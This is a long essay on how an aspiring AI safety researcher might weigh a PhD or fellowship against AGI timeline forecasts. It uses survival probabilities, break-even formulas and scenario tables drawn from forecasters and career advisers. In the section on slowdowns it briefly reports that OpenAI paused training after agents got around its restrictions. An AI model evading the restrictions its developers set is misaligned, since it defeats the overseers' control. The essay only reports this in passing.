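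Much of the spread comes from differing definitions. Metaculus users expect its two milestones to come four years apart, and the later one also requires physical skills, including assembling a model car. The two figures in Todd's interview also refer to different events. The forecasters he met meant the start of automated AI research, while Clark meant the point when AI has taken over the research. Someone could accept both figures without believing that the probability rises steadily from one to the other.

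The largest gap remains even when the definitions are similar. AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks is about as demanding a standard as the Forecasting Research Institute's, yet the November forecast gives it a substantial chance before 2028, while the institute's experts gave a median of 2050. Some of the difference arises because the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The institute's experts also answered months before the evidence that led to the November revision. Even allowing for both, the forecasts are many years apart because the two groups disagree about how AI will develop.

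### Why a median is not a date

A median of 2028 means an even chance of a longer wait. Lawsen made the same point about "ten-year timelines" in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023), using a Metaculus forecast that then had a median of July 2027 for one definition of AGI. The forecasters gave only a 7 percent chance that AGI would arrive during 2027, so a plan built around that year alone would have ignored most of the possibilities. They gave a 25 percent chance that it would come before August 2024, a 41 percent chance that it would come after January 2029, and an 11 percent chance that it would not come before 2050.

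Lawsen also thought nobody could forecast such an event very reliably, so people should spread their probabilities more widely than the Metaculus forecast did. Brendan Halstead widened his own forecast in August for the AI Futures Project. His model gave a 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035, but he thought this was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent.

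The graduate needs the *survival probability*, the chance that her planning horizon has not ended by a given date. If an automated coder would end it, a straight line between Halstead's two figures gives about a 70 percent chance that it ends before mid-2032, when she might finish a PhD, and so a survival probability of about 30 percent. That probability would be higher if a later event ended her horizon, and Halstead has moved his forecasts earlier since August, so this example shows the method and is not a current estimate.

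Two people whose forecasts have the same median may need different plans. With a median of 2030, one person might be almost certain the deadline will fall between 2028 and 2032, while another might see a 25 percent chance that it falls before 2028 and a 30 percent chance that it falls after 2045. Only the second has a good chance of a long career after a PhD.

80,000 Hours' primer gives a reason to expect a shape like the second person's. It argues that AI has advanced quickly because companies keep using much more computing power and many more researchers, and that this growth will probably hit limits between about 2028 and 2032. AGI therefore either comes fairly soon or is likely to take much longer. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would reduce its uncertainty, it replied that the uncertainty may grow if the evidence points to later dates, because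 the remaining probability spreads over more years and the inputs to AI progress grow more slowly in those years.

So a career plan has to work under more than one timeline. Mowshowitz criticises plans that would take too long if the crucial events happen in 2027, and also plans that depend on that date and have no fallback. He says small changes in how quickly AI progress accelerates can shift the dates a lot. To make her decision, the graduate would only need to estimate the chance that her horizon extends past each of three points: the end of the fellowship, the end of the PhD, and ten years after the PhD.

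### Whose forecast to trust

Employees of AI companies see models and research that outsiders don't, but they also gain when people believe their products are improving quickly. In April the AI Futures Project gave only limited weight to company researchers who expected automated research soon, since many other researchers expected it later. It still counted their view as some evidence, because if nobody at the companies had thought automated coding was possible by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt that it was.

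The companies' information proved valuable this autumn. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent, even in the fastest version of their model.

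Forecasters outside the companies had mostly expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's report. Mowshowitz thought people should have believed the companies sooner. That is reasonable for the speed of the companies' own research, which they can observe, but their staff have to extrapolate to predict the date of AGI, as outsiders do.

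METR's headline number is also less certain than it looks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that this makes their work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at the time.

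Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or projections from METR's benchmarks would predict. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, whereas real work is messier. He used little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic had not published comparable detail. Naam and METR therefore studied different companies and different kinds of work, so both could be right.

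Progress on tidy tasks may not carry over to messy ones. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, sees this as the largest uncertainty in his forecast. In an interview summarised by Tom Reed, he still expects that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could arrive within two to three years.

Past accuracy doesn't show which forecaster to rely on either. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75 percent. The scenario had been too fast, although its authors had always said it was faster than their median forecast. By November, their August model looked too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates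 progress.

Individual forecasts can also change quickly, and about twenty quarterly updates would come out during a five-year PhD. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November. A year later, he expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. As of the AI Futures Project's August post, Kokotajlo had lowered his chance of top-expert-dominating AI by the end of 2027 from 25 to 23 percent. By November, no one on the team put it below 35 percent.

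The November forecasts deserve substantial weight because they use the newest evidence. The slower forecasts also deserve some, because that evidence comes from one company, is partly secret, and provides little information about messy work. Adopting one group's median would therefore be unwise. The graduate could instead make her decision again under each forecast. If she would choose the fellowship under all of them, their disagreement doesn't affect her decision. If her choice changes between two forecasts, she can look into why they differ.

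### What a slowdown would change

Several of the shortest forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as they can. The AI Futures Project explicitly adopted this assumption in August, after finding that its members had been assuming different things. Anyone who uses its forecasts therefore has to add their own estimate of any slowdown.

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecast gives a 50 percent chance that the planning horizon ends by 2028 if nobody slows AI down. If there is a 30 percent chance of a slowdown that would certainly delay the end past 2028, the chance that it comes by 2028 falls to 0.7 × 50 percent, or 35 percent. Even an uncertain slowdown can therefore matter if it lasts long enough.

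The pauses in training so far have been too short to move the deadline much. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week halt to some of the company's training in August. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after agents got around its restrictions. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that it had released new versions of its models by late November. A few weeks' delay at one company adds little to a horizon measured in years, especially if its competitors carry on.

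The calls for a slowdown could eventually matter more. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the leading companies to slow down together. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not. Anthropic was still improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. OpenAI has since proposed that companies publish a measure of how quickly their basic training improves. This could help them check one another, but it wouldn't oblige any of them to stop.

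A binding agreement to slow AI development could add years. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a deliberate slowdown, developers hold AI at about the level of top human experts, and the most dramatic medical advances begin only in the late 2030s. The graduate would then be in her mid-thirties, with time to finish a PhD and use it. If the pause came after AI systems could already do AI research, the extra years would fall between automated R&D and the decisions that lock in a future, so a planner who treats automated R&D as the deadline wouldn't count them.

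She should be careful about using a possible slowdown as a reason to delay, because a slowdown depends partly on people already working in policy, communications and research. If she wants to help bring one about, she needs to be available before governments and companies decide whether to slow down.

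## Calculating whether a delay pays

Once the graduate has a forecast, she can calculate the *break-even gain*, which is how much a detour has to improve her work to be worth the time. The calculation is easiest if she starts by assuming she knows exactly when her planning horizon ends.

### With a known deadline

Suppose the horizon lasts *H* years and direct work would achieve one unit of impact in each of them. If she starts now, she achieves *H* units. If she first spends *d* years on a detour that does no direct good, she has *H − d* years left and achieves *1 + g* units in each. Here *g* is the proportional gain from the detour, not the growth rate it stood for in the 2014 formula. The two plans come out equal when

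(1 + g) × (H − d) = H

which rearranges to

g = d / (H − d)

The break-even gain is the time the detour takes divided by the time it leaves.

| Horizon (H) | Detour (d) | Years left | Break-even gain (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 year | 4 | 25% |
| 3 years | 1 year | 2 | 50% |
| 5 years | 2 years | 3 | 67% |
| 10 years | 5 years | 5 | 100% |
| 25 years | 5 years | 20 | 25% |

To justify the delay, a one-year course on a five-year horizon has to raise yearly impact by the same percentage as a five-year PhD on a 25-year horizon, because each takes a fifth of the time. The required gain rises steeply as the training takes up more of the horizon. On the eight-year horizon that the graduate considered earlier, a PhD would have to raise her yearly impact by 167 percent. On a five-year horizon, no gain would be enough because the PhD would leave no time to work.

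*How to get good at something useful*, part of the 80,000 Hours career guide, gives a rule of thumb that fits this formula. A person with only five years left to work can still come out ahead by spending one of them to become 30 percent more productive. The remaining four years are then worth 1.3 × 4 = 5.2 ordinary years, compared with 5 for starting at once, a gain of about ten weeks. If she became only 20 percent more productive, the total would be 4.8 years, and she would lose about ten weeks.

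80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it* describes a one-year delay that makes someone 30 percent more productive as "probably a good deal" over 4 to 15 years for people who expect AGI soon. With four years left, the delay slightly reduces total output, because three years at the higher rate equal 3.9 years at the original one. With 15 years left, it raises total output by about 21 percent. The break-even point is four years and four months, so anyone who thinks the deadline may come sooner needs a gain of more than 30 percent to justify the delay.

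The gain is easy to overstate because it has to be measured against what the person could do by the same date after direct work. If a PhD would triple what a graduate can do today, and five years in a safety job would double it, *g* is 50 percent, not 200. Ngo's guess that some years elsewhere might make a person ten times as valuable used a new graduate as the baseline, so it can't go into the formula as it stands. If someone would learn less from a detour than from the job, *g* is negative and the detour never produces a net benefit, however long the horizon.

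People also tend to achieve less in their first years in a job than in later ones, so she gives up less impact by taking a detour. The break-even gain is the impact she gives up during the detour divided by the impact direct work would have had afterwards. If her first five years in the field would be half as productive as the next five, a five-year PhD on a ten-year horizon has to add 50 percent to her later impact, instead of the 100 percent it would need to add if her productivity were constant.

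### With an uncertain deadline

Nobody knows *H*. A simple way to allow for this is to assume a constant *hazard rate*, *h*, the chance per year that the planning horizon ends if it has not ended already. The survival probability, or the chance that the horizon has not ended after *d* years, is then e^(−hd). With *h* at 0.1, it is about 90 percent after one year and 61 percent after five.

Under a constant hazard, someone who finishes the detour before the deadline faces the same future as on the day she started. The average time ahead of her is still 1/*h* years. The detour therefore multiplies the value of her career by the chance of finishing in time and by the gain, and it breaks even when the two cancel out:

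(1 + g) × e^(−hd) = 1, or 1 + g = e^(hd)

| Hazard rate (h) | Half the probability is gone after | Required multiple, one-year detour | Required multiple, five-year detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13.9 years | 1.05 | 1.28 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 years | 1.11 | 1.65 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 years | 1.22 | 2.72 |

With *h* at 0.1, the horizon lasts ten years on average, and a PhD must multiply her impact by 1.65 to be worth the delay. If she knew the horizon would last exactly ten years, the multiple would be 2. It is lower under uncertainty because the deadline sometimes falls much later than average, and the gain then lasts for decades. With *h* at 0.2, the average is five years, and a five-year PhD is worth the delay if it makes her 2.7 times as effective. It could never be worth it if the horizon were fixed at five years, because she would have no time left to work.

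In *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, a post addressed to effective altruists (EAs), tlevin (2022) estimated that delaying a policy career by one year reduces its lifetime impact by 10 to 20 percent. The estimate assumed that AI would arrive in roughly 20 years and that the person would get about four promotions before then, each tripling their impact. If each of the five ranks lasts four years, the final year provides about 17 percent of the total impact, and someone who starts a year late misses that year.

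Todd replied that this works only if AI is certain to arrive in year 20. For most people 20 years is a median, so there is a 50 percent chance that AI arrives later, when the person would be at their most productive. He assumed a 5 percent chance of AI each year, with productivity growing by 30 percent a year to a peak of 100 times its starting level, and found that a year's delay reduced expected lifetime output by 6.6 percent. A year of training would then be worth it if it improved all later work by about 7 percent. The yearly chance of AI accounts for about 5 percentage points of the loss, and retirement probably explains the rest, since a late starter also loses a year at the end of a normal career.

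tlevin accepted the point about medians but expected the risk to be low in the 2020s and higher in the 2030s. When Todd changed the yearly chance to 2 percent for ten years and 7 percent after that, the cost of delay rose to 8 percent. A rising hazard makes waiting more expensive, because the person gives up relatively safe years and keeps the dangerous ones.

In both of these models, a delay moves the whole career back, so the person loses a year at their peak. Lawsen later argued that a PhD is different because it mostly replaces a person's most junior years. He is right if the PhD teaches roughly what those years would have taught. A year spent on something unrelated delays the peak, so tlevin's way of counting suits it better.

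### Lawsen's calculation

In March 2023, Lawsen's *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* used a Metaculus forecast to assess a six-year delay, to January 2029. Forecasters gave a 9 percent chance that their AGI milestone had already happened and a 41 percent chance that it would come after the delay. If it had not already happened, the chance that it would come after the delay was therefore 41/91, or 45 percent. If work after the milestone is worthless, a career that starts six years late keeps 45 percent of its value, so the delay has to make the person about 2.2 times as effective to break even.

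This calculation uses only the survival probability at the end of the delay. That is exact under a constant hazard, because the average time ahead is then the same before and after. With any other forecast the time ahead changes, and the planner has to count all the years, each weighted by the chance that it comes before the deadline:

1 + g = (expected years from today) / (expected years from the end of the detour)

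The shortcut can be badly wrong when the deadline is known. If the horizon is certain to be exactly ten years, it will outlast a five-year PhD, so the shortcut gives a break-even gain of zero. The true break-even gain is 100 percent, because the PhD takes up half of the available time.

In Lawsen's example the error is in the opposite direction, making the required multiple too high. The forecasters gave an 11 percent chance that the milestone would come after 2050, so if it hadn't arrived by the end of the six-year delay, a person could expect many more years before it did. Joining his figures for August 2024, July 2027, January 2029 and 2050 with straight lines, and ignoring everything after 2050, gives about ten expected years, about four during the delay and six after it. The required multiple is therefore 10/6, or roughly 1.7, lower than his 2.2.

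Lawsen's figures match the forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The median was May 2027 in July 2025, June 2028 when Metaculus forecasters were polled in June 2026, and 3 September 2027 by late October 2026. The latest median is only about two months later than Lawsen's figure, but the wait has shrunk from more than four years to ten months.

A delay now needs a much higher multiple to be worthwhile. By October, forecasters put a little over a quarter of the probability on dates that had already passed, and a quarter on dates after 1 November 2029. Lawsen's division then gives a chance of about 25/73, or 34 percent, that a three-year delay ends before the AI arrives. The required multiple is 2.9, which is higher than it was for a six-year delay in 2023. The multiple is lower for Metaculus's more demanding question about general AI. Its median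 is November 2030 and its upper quartile October 2036, which puts the chance that a six-year delay ends in time at roughly 42 percent and the multiple at 2.4.

Like other AGI milestones, both make poor deadlines. An early version of the weaker one, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system to hold a convincing conversation in a Turing test, score 90 percent on a set of puzzles about ambiguous pronouns, do as well as a good student on the mathematics section of the SAT (a US college admissions exam), and explore all 24 rooms of an old Atari game after less than 100 hours of play. A system could do all this with most safety work left to do, and a far more powerful one could fail because its training data contained ten SAT papers. Lawsen's method is more useful to the graduate than his numbers, and she should apply it to the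 deadline she has chosen.

### Corrections to the simple model

A detour often produces something useful. Lawsen thought a PhD was usually closer to an entry-level research job than to more school, although the first year or two of an American PhD may be mostly classes. He pointed to Alex Turner's thesis and to a paper Collin Burns published in the second year of his PhD. A newcomer who goes straight into a job also spends a couple of years learning the basics, so the difference between the two paths in those years may be small.

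If the detour produces a fraction *f* of what direct work would have produced over the same years, both break-even formulas shrink by the same factor:

g = (1 − f) × d / (H − d) for a known deadline

g = (1 − f) × (e^(hd) − 1) for a constant hazard

For a five-year PhD the difference is large.

| Useful output during the PhD, as a share of direct work | Break-even gain at h = 0.1 | Break-even gain at h = 0.2 |
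|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 172% |
| Half | 32% | 86% |
| Four fifths | 13% | 34% |

The bottom row roughly matches the case where the graduate could start safety research in her second year. At a hazard of 0.2, a PhD like that has to meet about the same threshold as one with half the output at a hazard of 0.1, so her choice of supervisor can matter as much as a doubling of the hazard. Halstead's August figures implied a survival probability of about 30 percent for mid-2032, which corresponds to a hazard of slightly over 0.2. The right-hand column is therefore the relevant one for someone who takes the automated coder as her deadline.

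Work after the deadline may also be worth something. Lawsen assumed it was worth nothing for simplicity, but thought this very unlikely to be true, especially with a milestone as modest as Metaculus's. Suppose a five-year horizon is followed by ten years in which a person's work has a quarter of its earlier value. Those ten years count as 2.5 full ones, so the horizon becomes 7.5 years and the break-even gain for a two-year master's degree falls from 67 to 36 percent. A planner who has already chosen a late deadline would count the same years twice by also making this correction.

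80,000 Hours suggests averaging such considerations into a single "effective" horizon, with more weight on the years that seem most crucial, and averaging across scenarios if there are several. This works well for short detours, but it overstates the loss if one scenario ends before the detour does. For example, if horizons of 3 and 21 years are equally likely, the average is 12 years, which gives a break-even gain of 71 percent for a five-year PhD. But a person can lose only three years in the short scenario. The PhD leaves no years in that scenario and 16 in the other, for an average of 8 rather than 7, so the correct break-even gain is 50 percent.

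The result also depends on how widely the probability is spread. Lawsen advised spreading it over more years than the forecasters did. As he acknowledged, this adds weight to very early dates as well as late ones, so it isn't obvious whether it favours a delay.

A small example suggests that uncertainty about the hazard usually favors delay. Suppose one planner is sure that the hazard is 0.1, while another thinks it equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.2. The unsure planner puts the chance that the horizon ends within five years slightly higher, at 43 percent against 39. But she also sees a 50 percent chance that the average horizon is 20 years, in which case a PhD would be well worth the delay. Her required multiple is therefore 1.44, against 1.65 for the confident planner. The reduction depends on the chance of a long horizon, so becoming less sure only about whether the date is 2027 or 2029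 doesn't produce it.

These corrections mostly favour the detour, but there is still disagreement about how much timelines matter. In reply to Lawsen, Tristan Cook agreed that people should not plan around a median forecast and that personal fit matters, but he denied that the decision "doesn't depend much" on timelines. He thought that as forecasts shorten, fewer people should do PhDs, and those who do should be unusually well suited to them. Lawsen answered that fit can change the value of a PhD enormously, while timelines change the value of the options only a little.

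The formula supports Cook on the size of the effect. Moving the hazard from 0.05 to 0.2 raises the required multiple for a five-year delay from 1.28 to 2.72, which would reverse many decisions. Lawsen could still be right about a particular person, if the PhD would suit her so well or so badly that a factor of two wouldn't change the decision. His argument was also stronger in 2023. Todd noted in the same discussion that someone whose median moves from 25 years to 20 can almost ignore the change, but he thought the probability of AI within ten years could matter a lot. Apart from the number of years, he also objected that the calculation treats every year before the deadline as equally valuable.

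### Estimating the gain

These calculations depend on *g*, for which there is very little evidence. 80,000 Hours offers the college earnings premium as a rough guide. People who finish college earn around 50 percent more than people who stop after high school, and 80,000 Hours takes this as a sign that finishing college adds a lot of career capital.

Over a lifetime, US men with a bachelor's degree earn about $900,000 (58 percent) more than men with only a high school diploma. For women, the difference is about $630,000 (79 percent). Part of the gap exists because people who go to college differ from those who don't. Adjusting for family background, high school preparation and similar factors reduces it to 43 percent for men and 51 percent for women. 80,000 Hours accepts that these adjustments are imperfect, but reports that most researchers in the field think college substantially raises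 pay.

The premium measures the gain against roughly the right baseline, because people who skipped college have been working and learning in the meantime. But a college degree takes about four years, and a 50 percent gain makes up for that time only if the horizon is longer than 12 years. The lifetime totals probably already subtract some of the pay that students give up, in which case the yearly gain is higher and the threshold somewhat lower. Even so, the premium doesn't justify starting a degree on a five-year horizon.

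The economist Bryan Caplan found that the last year of college raises earnings by about 30 percent, while each of the first three adds only about 6 percent. Someone with one year left therefore faces almost exactly the 80,000 Hours trade-off, and needs a horizon of a little over four years for the delay to pay off. A single year that added 6 percent would require a horizon of nearly 18 years.

Caplan's explanation, the *sheepskin effect*, makes the premium harder to use as a measure of impact. Students presumably don't learn five times as much in their final year as in each earlier one, so employers seem to be paying largely for the diploma, which shows that a person can finish what they start. The credential can still help a graduate do more good if it gets her a job that she would do much better than the next candidate. If the next candidate would have done nearly as well, the credential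 raises her salary but does little good for others.

The premium is also an average over many occupations and whole careers, whereas she wants to know what one doctorate would add to AI safety work in the early 2030s. Pay is a particularly poor measure of impact in AI safety, where a nonprofit researcher may achieve more than a better-paid engineer. Some jobs also require a PhD, so she may be comparing two different careers rather than a slower and a faster route into the same one.

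She will probably find it easier to work backwards, by calculating the multiple she needs and then asking people who hire for the jobs she wants whether it is realistic. She should ask them to compare a new PhD with someone who has spent the same five years working in the field, because almost anyone will say a PhD is more useful than a new graduate.

Their answers may be mostly about access to senior posts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctorate would raise her chance of leading a research team from 10 to 35 percent, and that a team leader achieves three times as much as an ordinary researcher. Her expected impact per year would be 1.2 times an ordinary researcher's without the doctorate and 1.7 times with it, a gain of about 42 percent. At a hazard of 0.1, that gain would justify a PhD in which she did half as much safety research as she would in a job. At 0.2, she would need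 to do a little over three quarters as much.

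## Comparing plans across short, medium and long timelines

The break-even formulas vary the deadline and keep the plan the same. But the graduate would prepare quite differently for AGI next year than for AGI in 2042. The graduate could also choose a plan for each of several possible dates and then compare the plans.

### Kidd's method

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers, proposed a quick version of this exercise in 2023, in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*. "Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option with the highest value, and the tilde means "roughly". Kidd had noticed many people coming to believe that AGI was close and likely to end in disaster, and immediately dropping everything for research that might pay off within a few years. Many of them lacked the experience to add much that soon. Instead of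 telling them what to do, he sometimes gave them four steps:

1. Write down the probability that AGI arrives in 2027, in 2032 and in 2042.
2. Write down the best plan for someone who is certain of each date.
3. Estimate how much each plan would reduce the chance of catastrophe, counting only the difference this one person makes.
4. Weight each plan's impact by the probability of its date, and work towards the plan that scores highest.

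Suppose the graduate assigns a probability of 40 percent to 2027, 40 percent to 2032 and 20 percent to 2042. She would take the fellowship if she were planning for 2027, spend two years as a machine learning engineer and then apply to safety teams for 2032, and do the PhD for 2042. If those plans achieve a hypothetical 2, 8 and 20 units of impact on their own dates, their probability-weighted scores are 0.8, 3.2 and 4.0. She should do the PhD, even though she thinks 2042 is half as likely as either of the other dates.

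As Lawsen argued, someone who can do very little about AGI arriving in 2027 has little reason to plan around that date, even if she thinks it is likely.

Read literally, though, Kidd's last step scores each plan only on the date it was designed for. The fellowship would still have some value if AGI came in 2042, because she would have spent the years after it working and learning. The table adds invented figures for each plan's value on the other dates.

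| Plan | AGI in 2027 (40%) | AGI in 2032 (40%) | AGI in 2042 (20%) | Score on its own date | Score on all dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship now | 2 | 7 | 15 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| Two years of engineering, then safety work | 0 | 8 | 16 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| PhD | 0 | 1 | 20 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

Scoring every plan on every date reverses their ranking. Kidd suggests blending the plans, mainly for people who prefer a fairly certain modest impact to a gamble on a large one. The table gives a reason to blend them even for people who don't mind the gamble. His shortcut ignores each plan's value on the other dates, so it is safe only when that value is nearly zero.

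Kidd also warns people not to adjust their probabilities to suit the plan they already prefer. He adds that a plan's value can depend on how AGI is built. Someone who studies the inner workings of AI systems may achieve little if AGI arrives before their methods work on large models. Kidd wrote the post in half an hour after a few hours' thought, and claimed only that the model was probably worth considering.

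For the second step, Delaney's *What timelines to act on* gives a rough guide to which work suits which timelines. Policy work inside AI companies can matter on very short timelines, and US government policy work can matter on almost any. Policy work in China and middle-sized powers, building career capital, and growing the AI safety community matter more on medium and long timelines.

### A student's calculation

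In 2026 a first-year university student published an example on the EA Forum that scores two plans under two AI timelines. One plan is to enter technical research as fast as possible. The other is to stay in school, build foundations and perhaps help bring other people into the field.

| Plan | Short timelines | Medium timelines | Expected impact if equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter immediately | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
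| Invest first | 0 | 50 | 25 |

Investing wins easily. It still wins if the student is 80 percent confident in short timelines, by 10 to 4.4. If *p* is the probability of short timelines, entering immediately is better only when

5p + 2(1 − p) > 50(1 − p)

which requires *p* to be above about 91 percent. The student thought that so much confidence about something this uncertain would be worrying in itself.

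Entering immediately gains 5 units if timelines are short and loses 48 if they are medium, so short timelines must be more than 9.6 times (48/5) as likely as medium ones for it to be the better plan. The student said that the numbers were made up and that readers should try their own. Fairly modest changes to them move the threshold a long way.

| Change to the student's figures | Confidence in short timelines needed to favour immediate entry |
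|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| Investing yields 10 instead of 50 on medium timelines | 62% |
| Entering yields 20 instead of 5 on short timelines | 71% |
| Both of these changes | 29% |
| Entering yields 40 instead of 2 on medium timelines | 67% |

If both of the student's larger assumptions are changed, entering immediately is the better choice at even odds, so the conclusion depends on the invented inputs. The 91 percent figure for how sure a person has to be comes mostly from the assumption that someone who prepares will be 25 times as effective on medium timelines as someone who doesn't.

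That assumption is hard to defend. Todd has said that ten years working up through government might make someone 10 or even 100 times more able to help, but his estimate and Ngo's tenfold guess are both relative to a fresh graduate, not to someone who started work now. The student gave immediate entry only 2 units on medium timelines because it would use up savings without building deep foundations. Someone who entered now could also go back to university after three uneventful years. If they ended up with 40 of the 50 units, the threshold would be the 67 percent in the last row.

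### Objections to planning for later dates

Several commenters on Kidd's post thought newcomers underrate what they could do if AGI came soon. One knew of a few people who had made useful contributions within their first year, though most already had a background in machine learning. The same commenter also knew of respected senior researchers with only a few years' experience. Another had often heard people justify a PhD by saying they would have no impact on short timelines anyway, and thought these people had overlooked policy and public outreach.

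The examples of fast researchers are all successes, and most of those people had a head start that Kidd's intended readers lack. The point about other kinds of work is stronger. If the graduate considers only the research she could finish when she fills in the 2027 column, she may miss a communications or operations job she could do well this year. She should base her figure for each date on the most useful work open to her.

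A second complaint was that people's timelines keep getting shorter, so a planner should allow for further shortening. If she can predict which way she will revise her forecast, she should revise it now and plan with the new one. But the record is more mixed than the commenter suggested. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord cites a graph in which the average Metaculus forecast of the wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. He also notes that forecasts have converged. Kokotajlo's has moved later since 2023, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI who expects a longer wait, has moved his earlier.

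Kidd's choice of years also matters. A commenter who expected AGI within five years asked why he hadn't used 2024, 2026 and 2028, arguing that later dates would lead people to wait until they could no longer help. Someone replied that the years were a reasonable default given what the community believed, and that anyone could choose others. That default is less useful now, because AGI in 2027 would leave a newcomer almost no time whatever she does, and the next date is 2032. If AGI came in 2030, the fellowship would have led to about three years of work, while the PhD would be unfinished. The graduate would learn more from dates that separate her options, such as 2028, 2030 and 2040.

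Another commenter noticed that planning as if AGI were certain to come in a particular year, such as 2042, leaves out the value of learning. The graduate doesn't know when AGI will come or how good she is at research, and the fellowship would give her some evidence within months. Commenters recommended trying an internship or publishing something before starting a PhD, partly because safety research has fewer settled methods than ordinary machine learning, so being good at one doesn't guarantee being good at the other.

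To estimate how long she should explore, one commenter borrowed a rule from a mathematical puzzle about choosing the best of a series of candidates. The rule is to explore for the first 37 percent of the available time, then commit to the next option that beats everything so far. With 15 years left, that meant exploring for five or six years. Counting the four years she had already spent, mostly in software engineering, left about three, and counting a computer science degree as well left less than one. The puzzle also assumes that nobody can return to a rejected option, which isn't generally true of jobs. The result depends too much on these assumptions to give her a number of years, but the rule does suggest that most of the exploring should come early.

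The commenter also worried that the strain of working against one's own forecast could outweigh the benefit of the better plan. Suppose a person would have eight times as much impact on long timelines but thinks short ones are seven times as likely. Planning for long timelines has the higher expected impact, by 8 to 7, but the person would then spend years working as if their own forecast were wrong. With inputs this rough, a lead of 14 percent is close to a tie, and the person might as well choose the work that suits them better.

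### Todd's three scenarios

Todd plans with scenarios instead of dates. He outlined the scenarios in his 80,000 Hours interview and gave more detail in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast.

| Scenario | What happens | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Companies automate AI R&D within one to four years, and the feedback loop packs about five years of progress into 3 to 12 months | Powerful, general-purpose AI around 2028 to 2030 |
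| Slower | Growth in computing power slows and automated AI R&D takes longer; if there is no rapid feedback loop, progress depends on building many more chips | Automated AI R&D in the early 2030s, very powerful AI by the end of that decade |
| Plateau | Current methods run out, or further growth in computing power costs too much | A wait of possibly several decades |

Todd thinks the plateau is increasingly unlikely. It could still happen if AI can't do its own research by the time computing power hits its limits, around 2028 to 2032, because the remaining obstacles might then be hard to overcome.

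The scenarios are more useful than bare dates because the graduate can watch for the cause of each one. If growth in computing power slows in 2028 and AI systems still need human researchers, she has a reason to consider the plateau more likely and rethink a long degree. The scenarios also help her picture the world she would be working in. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, if AI R&D is automated very soon, there will be no binding international agreements on AI, and most governments and industries will have adopted AI only to a limited extent. The AI safety community will be fairly rich from its investments in AI companies but probably unable to spend most of the money well in time. In that world, someone already in a useful job would probably matter more than someone still saving to donate.

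Todd notes that some people say everyone should act as if the fast scenario were true, because the world would be least prepared for it, and change plans later if it turns out to be wrong. But a student who has just started college might not have graduated by 2029, and could help far more in the slower scenario. Todd averages the two views and suggests planning for a date a little later than the fast scenario. Young people should generally lean towards the slower scenario, while established people can concentrate on the fast one.

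He puts a person's best year where their rising ability to help crosses the falling leverage of work on AI. Strictly, the best year comes when the growth in ability just offsets the fall in leverage. If a given amount of help loses a fifth of its value each year, another year of preparation is worth it only while the person's ability is growing by more than 25 percent a year. A new graduate might manage that for a while, but a senior official almost certainly couldn't, so the two can need different plans even if they agree on every probability.

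In the podcast, Todd also recommended that everyone plan at least five or ten years ahead, because some of their most useful years may come after AGI.

### Spreading people across timelines

The graduate can't spend the next five years both doing a PhD and working in government, but a community can have people doing each. In an essay for Forethought, Ord argues that the community should treat its work as a portfolio because nobody knows when AI will transform the world. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80 percent range runs from 3 to 100 years.

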